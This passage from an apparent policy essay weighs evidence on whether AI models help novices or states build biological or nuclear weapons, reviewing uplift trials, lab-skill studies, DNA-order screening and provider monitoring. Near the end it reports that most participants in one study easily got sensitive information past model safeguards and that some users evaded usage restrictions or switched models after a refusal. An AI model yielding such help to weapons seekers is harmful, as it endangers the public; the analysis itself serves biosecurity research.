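In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that required no lab work. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task under one of the two conditions. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

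Novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat specialists without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. That comparison probably favors the novices, who had ample time, while the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

In one task, the researchers gave participants the published paper on which the problem was based, so the task mainly tested whether a model helps someone interpret a document. They thought this had probably narrowed the gap between the groups, since everyone had the key source from the start.

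The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may discard the good one.

AI companies have run their own smaller trials, in which people write a plan for a biological attack and experts grade it. In 2025 Anthropic found that participants with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies. A year earlier RAND, an American research institute, had found no significant difference between teams with and without a model. The two studies differ too much in design to measure progress, but their results are consistent with a large improvement in the models.

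A planning trial from November 2026 is harder to interpret. Reflection, an American AI company, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives a novice material help. But every participant had a model, so the trial could show at most whether Beam was more useful than Kimi K3. The sample was also small, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

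A good explanation is of little use to a buyer who can't act on it. An AI model might have helped Libya understand its weapon documents, but not make the components.

### Diagnosing faults

Models do well on written questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) describes a laboratory problem and lists statements about it, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true statement. The best model at the time scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Later models also do well on longer tasks. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming.

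When someone writes to a model, however, it depends on them to mention the facts that matter. An Iranian engineer who didn't know that a careless habit on the assembly floor was wrecking his centrifuges would not have thought to mention it. A visiting specialist might have noticed it by watching. Photographs can supply some of the missing details, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images did no better on the one task for which the researchers checked this.

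### Choosing among designs

An expert can also advise a programme on which design to pursue, as Schaab did in Iraq.

The best recent evidence on this kind of judgement is less favourable to models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genetics laboratories. The agents were given everything the laboratory knew at the time and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both leading models in September 2026, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

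The criteria measure agreement with the laboratory's decisions, so an agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment could lose marks. The tasks also come from research where nobody knew the answer, whereas a state copying a weapon that others have already built has fewer open questions and can find answers to some of them in published accounts.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two pandemic specialists to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model in November 2026, would come up with new biological threats when asked only simple, open-ended questions. They found it weak at this. The result is reassuring about invention, but the buyers in this history all wanted what another state already had.

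### Training hands

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest test of whether a model can teach someone to do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

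Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models did help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages of the tasks. In an analysis that was not part of the original plan, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

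Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video shows what healthy cells look like and how an experienced person holds the instruments, which is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

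Some of the failures were unrelated to manual skill, however. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on biological risks, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task that starts with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do at a desk.

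| Progress in the task, group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, because it accepted any request that included the right materials among others. On the new count, 31 of the 60 who started had chosen incorrectly, often after bad advice from a model, before manual skill became a factor. Of the 29 who had chosen correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded.

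According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If the same proportion of those people, a third, had also completed the other core tasks, about 11% of the group would have finished the whole sequence. That would be twice the actual rate but well short of the 27% that forecasters expected. The 11% estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognized bad advice in 2025 may also have been more skilled in the lab.

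The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Researchers can run a written test on a new model within days, but by the time a laboratory trial is published, AI companies have replaced the models it tested. The earlier laboratory trials were very small. Anthropic's had eight participants and found no uplift. Another had ten, and its results favoured the group with AI but were inconclusive.

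| Trial | People | Models | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Not named | Planning | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Claude | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mid-2025 | Desk problems | 4.2 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 | Laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without models |
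| Reflection, 2026 | Small, number not given | Beam and Kimi K3 | Planning | No clear difference between the models |

A buyer may also be able to do without skilled laboratory workers. Machines have long been able to copy DNA, and they are now taking over other laboratory work. In ABC-Bench, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. By November 2026, scientists in Shanghai had built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the instruments.

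Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still set up that laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with several breakdowns. The person requesting an experiment needs less skill, but somebody nearby still needs a good deal. A sect or state that bought such a laboratory would be like Urenco's "black box" customers, but would have no equivalent of Urenco to call when something broke.

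### Organising work

Most of the programmes in this history failed at least partly because of poor management. There is little evidence on whether a model could help with this. Sequitur Research, a company working for OpenAI, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The project would have taken several weeks in reality, and the model had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-stocked facility, and OpenAI said it had not yet decided what result would be concerning.

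Participants in Active Site's trial did each task separately, in a laboratory that others had equipped. They never had to join the steps into one project or find their own supplies, so the trial did not test whether they could organise the work.

A model can draw up a schedule and keep records, which Libya's programme did badly. It can do less about the fear and flattery that kept bad news from Saddam and Asahara. A leader could ask a model for a second opinion on his experts' reports, but its answer would depend on what those experts had written.

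### Does missing skill still hold buyers back?

In a 2025 essay, Montgomery expects AI and other new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks the obstacles that held back Khan's customers will limit these technologies too, and he expects AI to help both sides. It might speed up the design of centrifuge parts, for example, but also help analysts find where a state makes them. The essay does not cover models that answer an engineer's questions.

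Others take the opposite view. Brent and McKelvey state it most boldly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), writing that models are already "capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak make the most careful case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026). They argue that people reassured by the need for tacit knowledge have lumped together skills of very different difficulty.

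They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with a supervisor or in weeks alone, and can learn to carry out a whole written procedure in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented fault takes years. They regard only the expert judgement that takes longest to learn as a real barrier, and argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology do not need it. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

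In Active Site's trial, more than half of the group without AI models succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected beginners to find hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This is evidence against tacit knowledge as a barrier in cell culture, though AI played no part in the result.

The results for the core sequence support their case less, since about 94% of participants failed to complete it in eight weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues partly answer this by attributing many of those failures to bad choices of materials and methods. If so, beginners lacked judgement more than dexterity, and judgement is the part of an expert's help that text can convey. SecureBio has an interest in showing that the danger is serious, but anyone can check its count of who used which materials against the notebooks.

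Brent and McKelvey's claim does not fit the trial well, at least for novices. The participants had unfiltered models, a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours of bench time, and very few succeeded. But the claim is about motivated users, and people paid by the hour may give up sooner than a sect that kept returning to biological weapons after every failure. Some programmes would also start with more skilled people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and spot wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in cell culture, but nobody in their trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Iraq's centrifuge engineers, and even Endo, had much more technical knowledge than these participants.

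The trial is good evidence for Montgomery's view that having access to a technology is far from being able to use it, but weaker evidence that this will last. Khan's customers could seldom question the man who sold them drawings. A model can at least suggest a reason for a dimension that a drawing leaves unexplained, and the engineer can then ask what would happen if he changed it. The answer may be wrong, but the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in mid-2025 models had largely disappeared a year later.

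Nuclear weapons remain the strongest case for Dennis's view, because a buyer with good advice still needs a plant to enrich uranium. He also stresses that the first bomb depended heavily on ordinary skills. Many of its physicists had grown up building radios, so they could already solder, read a circuit diagram and find a fault. A country with few such people gains less from a model, however good the model's answers are.

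### Advice from a model, goods from the market

Few programmes would rely on a model alone. More plausibly, a buyer would ask a model which materials, equipment and services to order and how to use them, then get them from ordinary companies. The advice would help mainly by making those purchases more useful.

The weak buyer in the earlier probability model had a 0.4% chance of success when its purchases worked half as often as they should. Good advice that made them all work as intended would raise this to about 2%. If the advice also doubled the buyer's chance at the two steps it could not buy, from 0.2 to 0.4, the figure would be 7%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why advice that helps a little at every step can raise the odds more than one excellent purchase.

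In practice, the gains may not fully multiply. Three steps that each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make the whole sequence 2.7 times as likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for their three core tasks was only 1.3. Forecasters also expect the risk of an outbreak to rise much less than laboratory success does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory success.

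Active Site's trial included a small version of this mixed route, because participants had to pick what they needed from a stock list that also contained irrelevant items. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, people using models in 2025 put in their first requests sooner than people without models, but their requests were correct about as often. Most of the errors that later models have stopped making are errors about what to request, so newer models may have made the most difference to the mixed route.

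A buyer can also hire a contract laboratory, which carries out experiments for customers, most of them drug companies and universities. The customer needs no equipment and little practical skill, but has to specify the work correctly and judge whether the result is right. The laboratory may know only what the customer has told it, much like the Malaysian factory that worked for Khan.

### Checking DNA orders and customers

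Much modern biology starts with DNA that a company has made to order. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Many of the largest suppliers have done both voluntarily since 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

Made-to-order DNA is easier to screen than centrifuge parts. A DNA order describes the product itself, so a supplier can examine it without relying on the customer's account, whereas a steel tube reveals little about its purpose. DNA orders are a less effective chokepoint in other respects, because there are many suppliers and a laboratory can buy a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. In that case, the machine's manufacturer has to provide the check.

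The law has lagged behind the industry. In 2024 the US government told institutions with federal research money to buy only from DNA suppliers that screen their orders. The requirement applied to grant recipients, so it did not cover companies selling to private customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American protection in September 2026.

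Suppliers already have some legal duties. The Australia Group's members require export licences for genetic material from listed pathogens, so a company that exports such material needs to know what it is sending. But a list covers only what someone has recognised as dangerous. Many orders that match it come from people developing vaccines and tests, and a supplier that takes too long over them will lose business to a faster one. There is also no general equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on sharing denials, so when one company refuses an order, others may not learn of it.

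Contract laboratories have no widely adopted standard like the one DNA suppliers have. They are subject to the same laws on dangerous pathogens and exports as everyone else, but they largely decide for themselves how closely to question a new customer. A laboratory that does only one part of a project may see nothing suspicious. A catch-all rule is of little help to such a laboratory, as it would have been to Khan's Malaysian factory.

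These checks are likely to work better against a small group than against a government. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a lone attacker without information or materials may be stuck, but a state can mostly make or obtain both and has to be deterred in other ways. A state has the least need of a contract laboratory, and probably of a model too, because it can own laboratories and train biologists.

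### What is left to watch

Foreign experts and smugglers were a risk to the programmes that paid them because they travelled and left a trail of payments, and the authorities could arrest them or persuade them to talk, as the CIA persuaded the Tinners.

A model that runs on the buyer's own computers involves none of these people. Anyone can download a model whose maker publishes its weights, and after that no outside company sees the questions. Distillation can produce more such models. Montgomery expects a small net effect, but that depends partly on other governments noticing and reacting, as they did to Khan's network. They will react later if the advice leaves nothing to notice, as happened with Iraq's electromagnetic programme.

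When a model runs on its maker's computers, the company can read every question. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work on viruses and toxins that could have supported a biological weapons programme. In one, a group linked to a military research institute turned to another company's model when Claude refused to help. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

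The record of what the scientists asked Claude was more complete than any intelligence service's record of what Khan's customers wanted to know, but it did not show what the scientists intended. Gregory Koblentz, an expert on biological weapons at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research had any connection with a weapons programme. He would also want to know about the scientists' publications, institutions and funding. Some had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on who may use Claude, perhaps because they had something to hide or perhaps only because they wanted the best available tool. Export officials face the same uncertainty with dual-use goods.

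The safeguards are also uneven. Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards in place at the time. No American law required Anthropic to look for such cases or report them, and other companies may do neither.

Whatever advice a weapons programme gets, it still has to buy materials and equipment, order DNA or grow organisms, occupy a building and employ people who may fall ill, quarrel or leave. Aum left traces of such activities for years. Danzig found the Japanese police "remarkably lax" in following them up, but the few times they did act, the sect became alarmed and shelved its weapons work. Aum used sarin in Matsumoto almost nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway.
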